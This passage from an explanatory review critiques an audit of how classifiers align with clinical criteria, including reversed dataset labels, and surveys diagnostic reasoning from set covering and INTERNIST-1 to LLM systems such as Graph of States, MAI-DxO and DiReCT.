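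No model misclassified a critical case in the breast or heart data, so all the misalignment came from correct outputs that evidence other than the decisive symptoms could also guarantee. On breast tumours, the SGD classifier had the lowest misalignment rate, at about 14% (roughly 25 of the 180 cases), and the neural network had the highest. Rates were much lower on heart disease, at under 6% for the SGD classifier and about 14% for the neural network. With only 37 critical cases, that is about two patients and five, so the best and worst models differed by about three patients.

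Sonna and Grastien also counted how many positive outputs each feature value affected. In the heart data, having no coloured vessels, which is part of the critical property, affected the most outputs for both logistic regression (41 cases) and SGD (47). In the breast data, the leading features were outside the property. A small "worst radius", which describes the largest nuclei in the sample, affected 63 cases for SGD and 25 for the neural network. Sonna and Grastien suggest that clinicians could treat such a mismatch as a warning of misalignment. The contrast between the two datasets fits that idea, but the breast results alone do not, because SGD was better aligned than the neural network even though it depended on the radius more than twice as often.

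The mental health counts may seem the most alarming. Being a US citizen affected 158 of the 553 positive outputs for logistic regression and 165 for SGD, and having medical coverage affected 186 for the neural network. Sonna and Grastien name these as the leading features, but their table gives another feature a higher count, 173, for SGD.

OpenML's *Mental-Health-in-Tech-Survey* (2022), a public copy of the survey data, records respondents' country of residence, but not their citizenship, and whether their employer provided mental health benefits. It also records whether they had sought treatment, which is what the models predict. Someone whose employer pays for therapy may well be more likely to seek it. Coverage would then be a sensible reason for the model's output, but it is not a sign of illness, and a hospital that read "positive" as a diagnosis would misunderstand what the model predicts.

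### The labels appear to be reversed

The use of "positive" is a more serious problem in the breast and heart results. Sonna and Grastien say that 357 of the 569 tumours are positive for cancer, but the public dataset has 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones.

The critical property supports the same conclusion. It combines few dents in the outline of the nuclei with an even texture, and the feature that most often affected the SGD classifier's positive outputs was a small radius. Cancer cells tend to have large, irregular nuclei, so a pathologist would expect small, regular ones in a benign tumour. The error may come from how the classes are numbered. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) uses the letters M and B, but the version described in Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) Data Set (WDBC)* (1995) codes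 benign as 1 and malignant as 2. Someone used to 1 meaning "disease present" could easily misread this coding.

The heart data show the same pattern. *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988) lists 164 Cleveland patients without heart disease and 139 with it. In OpenML's *heart-c* (2014), the larger group has 165 patients, which is exactly Sonna and Grastien's count of positives. A two-class version on OpenML labels the majority class "positive", which here means that no major artery has narrowed by half or more. A copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle also has the classes reversed.

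The coloured vessels fit this reading too, because patients in the dataset with heart disease average about one coloured vessel and those without it about 0.3. The "typical angina" in the critical property seems to be a separate mistake. Only four women in the data of Janosi and colleagues have typical angina, and three of them have no coloured vessels, so they cannot make up 37 critical cases. Exactly 37 women have no coloured vessels and chest pain recorded as atypical or non-anginal, and all of them are free of heart disease by the dataset's definition.

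The labels are therefore almost certainly reversed in both datasets, so the supposed signs of cancer and heart disease indicate that the patient doesn't have the disease, and the "critical cases" are patients a doctor could reassure. A clinic that used the published properties as written would tell women with harmless lumps that they had cancer.

None of this affects the formal guarantee. If a solver proves that two findings are sufficient for output 1, the proof holds whether 1 stands for "malignant" or "benign", because it concerns only the model. The alignment percentages may also still measure how often the models could do without certain features. But they are no longer evidence about how models recognize disease from its decisive symptoms, which is what Sonna and Grastien set out to study. Researchers could still use their method to audit doctors' criteria for ruling out a disease,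 if someone checked the labels first.

Sonna and Grastien published the paper in the proceedings of the 2026 Australasian Computer Science Week. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written research summaries, reports that Sonna has since withdrawn it from the preprint server, but gives no reason.

### Properties mined from data

A cardiologist would have noticed the reversal at once. Despite their own definition, Sonna and Grastien took the critical properties from the data rather than from clinicians. They could instead have used guidelines or illness scripts, which are clinicians' organized knowledge of how a disease usually presents.

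A combination with no exceptions in a small dataset may have many elsewhere. If 8% of women with the heart property were exceptions to it, a random sample of 37 such women would still include no exceptions about one time in 20. Searching many combinations makes such a chance result more likely, and 13 yes/no features allow 2,288 combinations of three findings. The property for breast tumours has firmer support, with 180 cases, but these also come from a single dataset.

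Agreement is also harder to interpret when the properties are mined from the same records used to train the classifier. The classifier has probably learned the same regularities, so a high score may reflect only the shared data. If hospital staff always ordered a particular test for patients they already believed were ill, the order could become a "critical property" with no exceptions in the records, and the model would score higher for relying on it. Clinicians who wrote down the properties beforehand would leave the order out.

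### Turning measurements into yes/no features

Sonna and Grastien split most measurements at a threshold before training the models. A worst radius of 14.96 then counts as small, while 14.98 and 30 both count as large. For the breast data they used the median, which puts half of the tumours on each side regardless of biology. For the heart data they chose thresholds from clinical knowledge, and they suggest that this may explain the better alignment, though they did not test the idea thoroughly. The datasets also differ in disease, number of features and critical property, so a fair test would apply both kinds of threshold to the same patients.

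Thresholds can also hide how closely features are related. Sonna and Grastien's list of key breast features includes the radius, perimeter and area of the nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

Duplicate entries can make a model fail the strict test, because one explanation without the critical property is enough to fail it. Suppose a hospital records ST elevation twice, once from the ECG machine and once from the doctor's note, and the two entries always agree. A model that returns "positive" for either entry has two explanations, one for each. If the critical property is the machine's entry, the model fails because of the doctor's note, although both record the same finding. Cooper and Amgoud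 compare explanations by their coverage, the set of records each one explains. The two explanations here cover the same possible patients, so an audit that used coverage could discard one as redundant. It would also have to recognize that the remaining entry stands for the critical property.

### Additional evidence

Sonna and Grastien acknowledge that the strict test can penalize a model for detecting more than the critical property, so they propose the relaxed test. They suggest that clinicians could also use it to try out hypotheses on patients who are not critical cases. They report no results for the relaxed test.

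One argument for strictness is that clinicians who must act within minutes may want an output that depends on the decisive sign, so they can check that sign and know what the diagnosis is based on. But a model that also responds to troponin and chest pain will detect heart attacks in patients without ST elevation, and it will give the right output for the man even if a technician misplaces the ECG leads. Doctors would not criticize a colleague for having a second good reason like these. Much of the misalignment in the breast data may also come from good second reasons, since a small radius is reasonable evidence that a tumour is benign.

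The relaxed test has the opposite weakness. A model that returns "positive" for ST elevation or for age over 65 passes because one of its explanations for the man, ST elevation, is a good one, yet it would diagnose a heart attack in every healthy 70-year-old. Neither test distinguishes this model from the one that uses troponin and chest pain, since both models fail the strict test on the man and pass the relaxed one.

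Telling bad evidence from extra evidence takes medical knowledge about each alternative explanation. Whenever the audit marks a correct output as misaligned, it already produces one explanation that omits the critical property, and a solver can list the others. A cardiologist could accept {troponin, chest pain}, reject {over 65}, and ask for more information about anything unfamiliar. Counting only the rejected explanations would be slower than computing an alignment percentage, but it would penalize a model only for bad evidence.

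## Inferring a differential diagnosis from a patient's findings

Cardiologists can tell good evidence from bad because they know what diseases do to the body. A program that infers diseases from findings needs the same knowledge, and one of the oldest ways to supply it is a list of diseases with the findings each can cause.

### Diseases that cover the findings

In 1983 James Reggia, Dana Nau and Pearl Wang used such a list to define diagnosis as a set covering problem. It has four parts:

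- D, the possible diseases
- M, the possible findings
- C, the causal links, each of which pairs a disease with a finding it can cause
- M⁺, the findings this patient has

A set of diseases covers the patient's findings, M⁺, if every finding is linked to at least one disease in the set. Reggia, Nau and Wang counted a cover as an explanation only if no other cover contains fewer diseases. The differential diagnosis is then all the smallest covers.

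Suppose a patient has pleuritic pain (sharp chest pain when breathing in), a swollen leg and a high fever. The program has information on three diseases, including cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the skin and the tissue under it.

| | Pleuritic pain | Leg swelling | High fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Can cause | Can cause | Can cause, but rarely does |
| Pneumonia | Can cause | – | Can cause |
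| Cellulitis of the leg | – | Can cause | Can cause |

If the original leg clot counts as part of pulmonary embolism, embolism alone covers all three findings, so it is the only smallest cover and the whole differential diagnosis. But a doctor compiling the list might well leave out the link between embolism and high fever because embolism so rarely causes one. No single disease would then cover the findings, and the program would return all three possible pairs of diseases, tied as smallest covers.

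Yun Peng and Reggia later preferred a weaker requirement they called irredundancy. A cover is irredundant if removing any disease from it would leave some finding without a cause. With the rare link included, {embolism} and {pneumonia, cellulitis} are both irredundant, so the pair stays on the list although it is larger. Smallest and minimal formal abductive explanations differ in the same way, and the mathematics is closely related. Each finding has a set of possible causes, and a cover is a hitting set for those sets.

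The computation needed to search for covers grows quickly with the number of diseases. With 500 diseases, there are about 125,000 pairs and 20 million triples to consider, and finding a smallest cover is NP-hard in general. A long list of covers is also of limited use to a doctor, because set covering does not account for how common each disease is.

INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed in the 1970s, ranked its hypotheses by a point score. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it could explain, and more points if the finding strongly suggested that disease. It lost points for findings that are usual in the disease but that the patient lacked, and for findings it could not explain. The penalty was heavier for the unexplained findings that most needed an explanation.

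The program compared a disease only with its competitors. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. In the patient above, embolism and pneumonia would compete, while pneumonia and cellulitis would not, since each explains something the other can't. Once one disease was far enough ahead of its competitors, INTERNIST-1 accepted it, set aside the findings it explained and started again on the rest. It could therefore diagnose several diseases in one patient, but if it accepted the wrong disease early on, it could set aside findings that another disease had caused.

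Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tested the program in 1982 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They judged that it diagnosed about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases, and that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Adding probabilities

Points like these are a rough substitute for probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing the findings is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the findings if H is true. If the findings are independent of one another once H is fixed, their likelihoods can simply be multiplied:

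P(H | pain, swelling, fever) ∝ P(H) × P(pain | H) × P(swelling | H) × P(fever | H)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the calculation works.

| | Prior | Pleuritic pain | Leg swelling | High fever | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism alone | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.000056 |
| Pneumonia with leg cellulitis | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.000192 |

The two-disease hypothesis ends up about 3.4 times as likely as the single disease, embolism, even though embolism is simpler and starts out ten times as likely. Pleuritic pain multiplies the odds in favor of embolism by 1.75, and the swollen leg halves them. The fever then divides them by 30, which reverses the order. Without the fever, embolism would be almost nine times as likely as the two-disease hypothesis.

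The result is sensitive to the rate of high fever among embolism patients. If it were 7% instead of 2%, the two hypotheses would be about equally probable. The independence assumption matters for the same reason. A clot that kills a patch of lung tissue can cause both pleuritic pain and a raised temperature, so embolism patients with the pain may have a fever more often than embolism patients in general. Multiplying the separate likelihoods would then underestimate the probability of embolism.

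In 1987 Peng and Reggia combined set covering with probabilities, which lets a program calculate the prior and likelihood for a pair of diseases from those for each disease. They assumed that diseases occur independently. If pneumonia has a prior of 0.02 and cellulitis 0.05, the pair has a prior of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. They also assumed that each disease causes a finding independently of the others. Suppose pneumonia causes a high fever in half of patients and cellulitis in a fifth. Someone with both diseases has no high fever only if neither causes one, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the likelihood of a high fever is 0.6.

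The same rules score every cover of the patient's findings, including the redundant ones. The percentages are calculated as if these were the only possible explanations, and they omit a small correction for the diseases that each hypothesis leaves out.

| Hypothesis | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and cellulitis | 0.000192 | 54% |
| Embolism and cellulitis | 0.000067 | 19% |
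| Embolism alone | 0.000056 | 16% |
| Embolism and pneumonia | 0.000033 | 9% |
| All three | 0.000004 | 1% |

Embolism with cellulitis is slightly more probable than embolism alone, even though embolism alone covers all the findings. Irredundancy is therefore only an approximate guide to probability, and it works best when every additional disease is rare.

The table also shows why a doctor needs more than the best explanation. Pneumonia with cellulitis, which involves no clot, is easily the most probable hypothesis, but the four hypotheses that do involve a clot have a combined probability of about 45%. A doctor who accepted the top hypothesis and skipped the scan would miss a potentially fatal embolism in nearly half of such patients.

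### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Medical students learn to apply Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more things than necessary, by looking for one disease that explains all the findings. The usual counterargument is Hickam's dictum, attributed to the physician John Hickam, that a patient can have any number of diseases at once.

Each additional disease multiplies the prior by another number below one, so simpler hypotheses start with a higher prior, ten times higher in this example. Without the fever, that difference would have made a single disease the more probable diagnosis, consistent with Occam's razor. The fever makes two diseases more probable, consistent with Hickam's dictum, because one disease explains the findings badly and two explain them well. Since the prior already favors simpler hypotheses, adding a separate preference for simplicity would penalize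 the second disease twice.

The size of the penalty depends on the patient. Two new diseases in the same week would be a considerable coincidence in a healthy 25-year-old. An 80-year-old may already have heart failure, diabetes and lung disease, and including these known conditions in a hypothesis adds no penalty. One disease can also make another more likely. An infection that keeps someone in bed raises the risk of a clot, so multiplying the two priors, as Peng and Reggia's model does, would underestimate how often they occur together.

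A case that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 shows what can go wrong when a program too readily attributes a patient's findings to several causes. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI's GPT-5 focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that involved many factors. A second system, built on a language model, linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a blood test for vitamin C confirmed. This one deficiency explained the findings that GPT-5 had attributed to several causes.

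### From findings to diseases and back

A language model learns associations between diseases and findings from text, and it produces a differential diagnosis by continuing a prompt that describes the patient. It has no table of links or priors that a doctor could inspect. Some developers supply links from a medical knowledge graph, while others rely on what the model has learned and try to structure how it uses that knowledge.

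*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dual-Inf, a method in which a large language model reasons from findings to diseases and back. The first call to the model uses the patient's findings to list possible diseases, with reasons for each. The second recalls the findings that each disease typically causes. The third compares those expected findings with the patient's note, checks whether anything is missing, and filters out diseases that look doubtful. Dual-Inf sends the doubtful diseases back to the first step for another attempt, for up to about five rounds.

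For the patient with the fever, the forward step might list embolism, pneumonia and cellulitis. The backward step would then list what embolism typically causes, such as sudden breathlessness, chest pain and a fast pulse, and the comparison would show that high fever is not among these findings. INTERNIST-1 made much the same comparison, but it subtracted points for missing and unexplained findings instead of relying on a language model's judgement.

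Zhou and colleagues had no suitable test for such a system, so they built a dataset of 570 notes, averaging 114 words, from nine areas of medicine. The texts come from exercises in medical books and from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed, though the researchers call them clinical notes. Two physicians independently wrote a differential diagnosis and supporting reasons for each note, and a third settled their disagreements. The average note has 4.6 diagnoses, with about three reasons for each.

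With GPT-4 as the underlying model, Dual-Inf's differential diagnoses had an accuracy of 0.533 against the physicians' lists, compared with 0.472 for a method that has the model reason through the case several times and combines the answers. The gains were similar with three other models. Dual-Inf improved the reasons for the diagnoses more than the diagnoses themselves. The reasons' agreement with those of the physicians, as scored by GPT-4o, rose from 0.334 to 0.446, and clinicians who read a sample also preferred Dual-Inf's reasons.

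Zhou and colleagues argue that the test is trustworthy because their physicians wrote the lists and reasons themselves, so these couldn't have been in any model's training data. That is true of most of each list, but the disease that the original exercise was about may have been in the training data, since the exercises are public and many have published answers. The dataset also doesn't rank the diagnoses by likelihood, so a system gets the same credit for a probable disease as for an unlikely one.

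Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the backward step is also limited, because it relies on the model's existing knowledge. If the model wrongly associates embolism with high fever, it will probably make the same error in both directions, and the comparison will show no mismatch.

### A graph of hypotheses

In *Graph of States*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the record of the reasoning outside the model's generated text. They had first tried general prompting methods on diagnostic tasks, but the models repeatedly invented evidence, lost track of what they had already checked, kept hypotheses despite contrary results, and stopped at a superficial diagnosis.

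Their system, also called Graph of States, stores a causal graph whose nodes are symptoms, hypotheses and pieces of evidence. Links in the graph record which symptoms prompted a hypothesis, which hypothesis is a more specific version of another, and which evidence supports or refutes it. The system also records how specific the hypothesis under investigation is. Together, the graph and this level of detail make up what Luo and colleagues call the belief state. A diagnosis proceeds as follows:

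1. A language model in the role of a primary physician reads the symptoms and proposes some broad hypotheses, each with a level of confidence.
2. The program selects the one with the highest confidence as the focus.
3. Copies of the model in the roles of laboratory physician, pathologist and radiologist request test results that bear on it.
4. The "primary physician" adds the results to the graph and revises the confidence levels.
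5. If the leading hypothesis is ahead of the next by a set margin and has enough supporting evidence, the system moves on to more specific versions of it, or reports it if it is already specific enough.
6. If new evidence topples a broad hypothesis that the current one depends on, the program deletes everything below it and turns to the alternatives.

A doctor who first suspects a lung infection, then narrows it to bacterial pneumonia, would follow step 6 on seeing a clot on the scan. Fixed rules govern these moves, so the model can't just continue with pneumonia. However, the confidence levels come from the model, not from a calculation with priors and likelihoods. The rules also treat hypotheses at the same level as competing with each other. If a patient has both pneumonia and cellulitis, each hypothesis could keep the other from getting far enough ahead, unless the model proposed the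 pair as a single hypothesis.

Luo and colleagues tested Graph of States on published case reports from DiagnosisArena, a collection of difficult cases from leading medical journals. They gave it only the patient's complaint and physical examination, and it had to request any other tests. Graph of States and the eight methods they compared it with all ran on GPT-5.1. A clinical researcher spent more than 110 hours judging whether each answer matched the published diagnosis, and a language model also judged the answers.

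| | Exact matches, human judge | Exact matches, model judge | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of States | 39.86% | 31.88% | $0.12 |
| Best of the other eight methods | 26.09% | 23.19% | $0.73 |
| Graph of States without the causal graph | – | 12.32% | $0.12 |
| Graph of States without the rules for changing level | – | 12.32% | $0.17 |

The human judge also rated 79% of the system's answers as at least relevant, so the system often suggested something related to the correct disease without naming the exact one. The model judge was less dependable. When Luo and colleagues had it score the same ten answers five times, its scores for four of them changed.

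The fall from 31.88% to 12.32% without the causal graph exaggerates the graph's value. The rest of the system was designed around the graph, so no one would have built the version without it. That version did worse than every other method, including a single model that just reasoned step by step (21.01%). A fairer estimate of what the whole design adds is its lead over the best alternative, which was about nine points, or 14 points with the human judge.

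Luo and colleagues started with 150 cases and excluded 12 because the published diagnosis was wrong or impossible to reach from the record. One was a man in his 90s with abdominal pain that spread to his back. His scans showed a bulging, clotted abdominal aorta, which is what Graph of States diagnosed, but the published diagnosis was an electrical quirk of his pacemaker. In set-covering terms, that diagnosis didn't cover the complaint that had brought him to the doctor. Excluding such a case is reasonable, though it would be better if the people deciding hadn't seen their system's answer. The exclusions could not have changed the ranking, because even if Graph of States had failed on all 12 cases and the best alternative had solved every one, Graph of States would still have had the higher human-judged score, 37% to 32%.

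### Current models on medical tests

*Wiring the 'Why'* distinguished between generating hypotheses and selecting them. A follow-up, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), tested eight language models on 27 datasets and evaluated the two tasks separately. It also separated tests that provide all the evidence at the start from interactive ones, in which the model must request it.

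MedCaseReasoning, a dataset that Kevin Wu and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than 14,000 cases from published case reports, each with the reasons clinicians gave for their diagnosis. Researchers can therefore score a model's reasons as well as its answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the open model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 64% of the clinicians' reasons. This measure does not penalize a model for adding false reasons. AbductionBench uses the cases only to test whether a model names the correct diagnosis.

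| Dataset | What the model does | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | Reads the whole case and names a disease | 66% | 38% |
| VivaBench | Questions a simulated patient or examiner, then names a disease | 58% | 34% |
| Med-Inquire | As above | 44% | 18% |
| MedQDx | As above | 40% | 29% |
| DDXPlus | Asks questions, then chooses one disease from a list | 44% | 33% |

GPT-5.6-Luna had the best score on MedCaseReasoning when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 62% when it answered directly. Writing out the reasoning helped most models on these cases, but it often made answers worse on non-medical tests that asked for open-ended hypotheses.

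Interactive diagnosis looks harder, as one would expect when a model must decide what to ask. The table can't show how much harder, because the datasets contain different patients. In the interactive tests, a relevant first question was associated with a correct final answer. Questions became less relevant as the consultation continued. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last, partly because only the difficult cases last that long.

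Models also scored far higher when they could choose the diagnosis from a list. On DiagnosisArena, the collection that Luo and colleagues used, a language model picked the right disease from a set of options in about 75% of cases. Graph of States, which had to request the tests and name the disease itself, was right in 40%. The two evaluations used different models and different samples of cases, so the list of options may account for only part of the gap.

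Salimi and colleagues used a cybersecurity task to test whether models revise their hypotheses as evidence arrives. The models received evidence about an attack in four to six batches and named a culprit after each. They named the same culprit every time in 78.5% of 400 runs, and moved from a wrong first answer to a correct last one in only seven. Diagnosing patients is a different task, but it also requires dropping a hypothesis when new findings contradict it, for example by no longer treating an embolism once a scan has shown pneumonia instead.

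These scores are rough, and they understate what AI can do at the end of 2026. Each dataset contributed 50 cases, so a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. This may be why one of the smallest models scored best on DDXPlus. Another language model graded the free-text answers, and Salimi and colleagues did not systematically check its grading. The eight models did not include the strongest ones available, and the interactive tests ran with the models' built-in reasoning turned off or at its minimum.

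### Microsoft's simulated consultations

The most prominent test of interactive diagnosis appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's researchers reported a system that diagnoses step by step, the same one that recognized the scurvy. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

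The cases come from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series that Miller, Pople and Myers used for INTERNIST-1. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 of the cases into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

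A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when a request would uncover it. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a realistic result. The first design answered "not available" instead, which revealed that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. A second model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

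Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, looks for findings that contradict it and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The five then agree on the next question, test or diagnosis. MAI-DxO is much like Graph of States, but it relies on a role-played doctor to raise objections, whereas Graph of States uses a fixed rule.

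In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with about 36% for physicians who could look things up, 字母榜 reports. In the 2025 version, physicians without reference works or search engines had scored 20%. *SDBench*, the project's website, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, also describes a second set of cases, drawn from anonymized hospital records. These are a useful check because the journal's cases are famous, and some of them may have been in a model's training data along with their answers. MAI-DxO was more accurate than the physicians on both sets and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

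Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% right without the panel of doctors, at an average cost of $7,850 per patient in tests and visits. With the panel, it got 79.9% right for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. For a model this strong, the panel mainly saved money on tests. It improved accuracy more for other models, with an average gain of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

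The comparison between MAI-DxO and physicians is less fair than the headline figures suggest, because the physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. By contrast, the INTERNIST-1 study included the journal's invited experts, who beat the program. A fair comparison would test MAI-DxO against a specialist in the relevant field or a generalist who could consult one.

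The simulation held up well when Nori and colleagues checked it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. Other physicians graded 112 final diagnoses, and their grades closely matched the Judge's. In four of the five disagreements, they thought the Judge had been too strict. However, the Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis when it makes up a test result, so the made-up results may fit the true disease a little better than a real patient's would, and this weakness is harder to rule out.

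The scoring also favours Occam's razor. An answer that adds an unrelated disease to the correct one gets a 3, which counts as wrong. This discourages systems from listing every possible disease, and it suits cases that a journal chose for their satisfying solutions. Ordinary patients more often have findings that a single diagnosis doesn't explain. A system tuned on the journal's cases might learn to look for a single disease that explains all the findings, even when the patient is an 80-year-old with three common diseases.

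Simulated patients also answer every question clearly and in clinical language, while real patients may forget when the pain began, leave out a stomach bypass because it was years ago, or be too ill to talk. Every case in the journal series involves a serious condition, so the study can't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only has a cold.

The gap between AI and doctors is smaller in more ordinary medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study under emergency room conditions, where doctors have little time or information. An OpenAI model that received the patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Microsoft now plans to work with an American medical centre to let real patients use MAI-DxO directly.

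## What structured clinical reasoning and medical knowledge graphs make visible

When a language model diagnoses the woman who has a swollen calf, it usually gives its reasons in a paragraph. It might write that her recent surgery and sudden breathlessness strongly suggest a pulmonary embolism and that her other findings fit. A doctor may agree but can't easily check the explanation, because it doesn't identify the other findings, explain why surgery matters or mention an alternative diagnosis. Teachers of medicine have long had the same problem with students' reasoning, so they ask students to set out a diagnosis in parts.

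### Taking a rationale apart

A problem representation is a one-sentence summary of the case in general medical terms. For this patient it might be "a 62-year-old woman, nine days after a knee replacement, with sudden breathlessness, pleuritic chest pain, a fast pulse and swelling of one leg". The sudden onset and the swelling of only one leg make heart failure less likely, because it usually comes on more slowly and swells both legs. A reader can check each item against the record and notice omissions, such as that the leg has been swollen since the day of the operation.

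An illness script describes who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and which findings follow. The script for pulmonary embolism includes recent surgery or long immobility, a clot that travels from a leg vein to the lung, and sudden breathlessness with chest pain. A student who compares the woman's case with this script and the one for pneumonia has to say which parts match and which don't, and so has to state that the swollen calf counts against pneumonia.

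Diagnostic schemas start from a symptom instead of a disease. A schema for sudden breathlessness might divide the causes among the airways, the lung tissue, the space around the lungs, their blood vessels and the heart. If a rationale never mentions the space around the lungs, its author has probably not considered a collapsed lung.

Published criteria set the rules in advance. For example, doctors use the Wells score to decide how to test for pulmonary embolism.

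| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or immobility in the past four weeks | 1.5 | Yes |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Leg swelling with tenderness along the deep veins | 3 | Swelling, but no record of tenderness |
| Other diagnoses less likely than embolism | 3 | The doctor's judgement |
| Previous clot | 1.5 | None recorded |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | None recorded |
| Cancer | 1 | None recorded |

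A total above 4 means an embolism is "likely". The woman has only 3 points, from surgery and a fast pulse. She passes the threshold if her calf hurts when a doctor presses along the veins, or if the doctor considers embolism more likely than any other diagnosis, which is close to the doctor's original question. The score still relies on judgement, but it replaces "her other findings fit" with an examination that nobody has recorded and an opinion that a particular doctor has to defend.

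### Reasoning trees

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can set out a diagnosis in this way. They used 511 notes on hospital patients, covering 25 groups of diseases. For each group, they turned published guidelines into a tree that branches from a broad diagnosis, such as a suspected stroke, to specific ones, such as a stroke from bleeding in the brain. The tree lists the criteria that support each diagnosis.

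Nine physicians used the trees to explain the diagnosis in each note, and three senior colleagues checked their work. Each step of an explanation gives a passage from the note, the diagnosis it supports, and the reason it supports that diagnosis. A typical note has eight or nine such passages.

The language model received the same notes without the diagnosis. It chose a disease group, picked out passages, and moved down the tree one branch at a time as long as something in the note supported the next diagnosis. Wang and colleagues then compared its steps with the physicians'. The explanation score is the number of steps that match in passage, reason and diagnosis, divided by the number of passages that the model or the physicians picked.

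| What GPT-4 turbo received with the note | Correct diagnoses | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible diagnoses | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| The trees without criteria | 61.0% | 21.0% |
| The trees with criteria | 61.1% | 27.3% |

The structure made GPT-4 turbo's explanations more like the physicians' without making its diagnoses more accurate. Wang and colleagues caution that the first row is only a rough comparison because the plain list used a different prompt. Among other models, adding criteria to the trees raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.2% but lowered GPT-3.5 turbo's from 45.5% to 41.3%.

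Some of the gain in explanation score is unsurprising, since the physicians worked from the same criteria the model received. A model that repeats a criterion in the guideline's terms will match a physician who did the same. Wang and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with physicians, so a model could score 100% with reasons that had no influence on its output.

The trees are more useful for locating errors. In one case, GPT-4 diagnosed a stroke from a blocked vessel in a patient who had bleeding in the brain. The tree shows two mistakes. GPT-4 treated a temporary loss of vision as proof of a blocked vessel, although under the guideline this symptom supports only a suspected stroke. It also identified the decisive finding, a haematoma (a collection of blood) in the brain, but attached it to the wrong place in the tree. A doctor could correct both steps in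 seconds, whereas the mistakes would have been easier to miss in a fluent paragraph.

Each note in DiReCT has only one diagnosis, and Wang and colleagues left out the relationships between diagnoses because even doctors find them difficult. The explanation therefore shows why a disease fits the patient but not why other diseases fit less well, although a doctor wants both from a differential diagnosis.

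Seventy-three of the notes didn't contain enough evidence for their own diagnosis, perhaps because someone had omitted a test, so the physicians added plausible findings to complete them. With the trees and criteria, GPT-4 turbo correctly diagnosed 59% of the completed notes but only 26% of the originals. Without the criteria, it correctly diagnosed 33% of the originals. That difference is only about five patients, but one would expect it from a procedure that stops when it runs out of supporting evidence. A doctor might prefer to be told that the evidence for those patients was incomplete.

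### Saying what is missing

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a set of language models that check a patient's note against diagnostic criteria. ConfiDx returns a diagnosis, the passages that support it, and a label for whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, it also returns the criterion that the note fails to meet.

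One of the test patients had acute liver failure. The model listed brain swelling on a scan, abnormal blood results and the recent onset of symptoms as evidence. It then labelled the diagnosis uncertain because the note did not rule out a history of cirrhosis (long-term scarring of the liver). A sudden worsening of cirrhosis might also explain the findings, and would need different treatment. The same language model without the extra training diagnosed a severe build-up of acid in the blood and labelled the evidence sufficient.

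This example depends on the difference between a note that doesn't mention cirrhosis and one in which a doctor has written "no cirrhosis". Free text tends to blur this difference. A checklist has a separate line for the criterion, so someone has to decide which kind of note it is.

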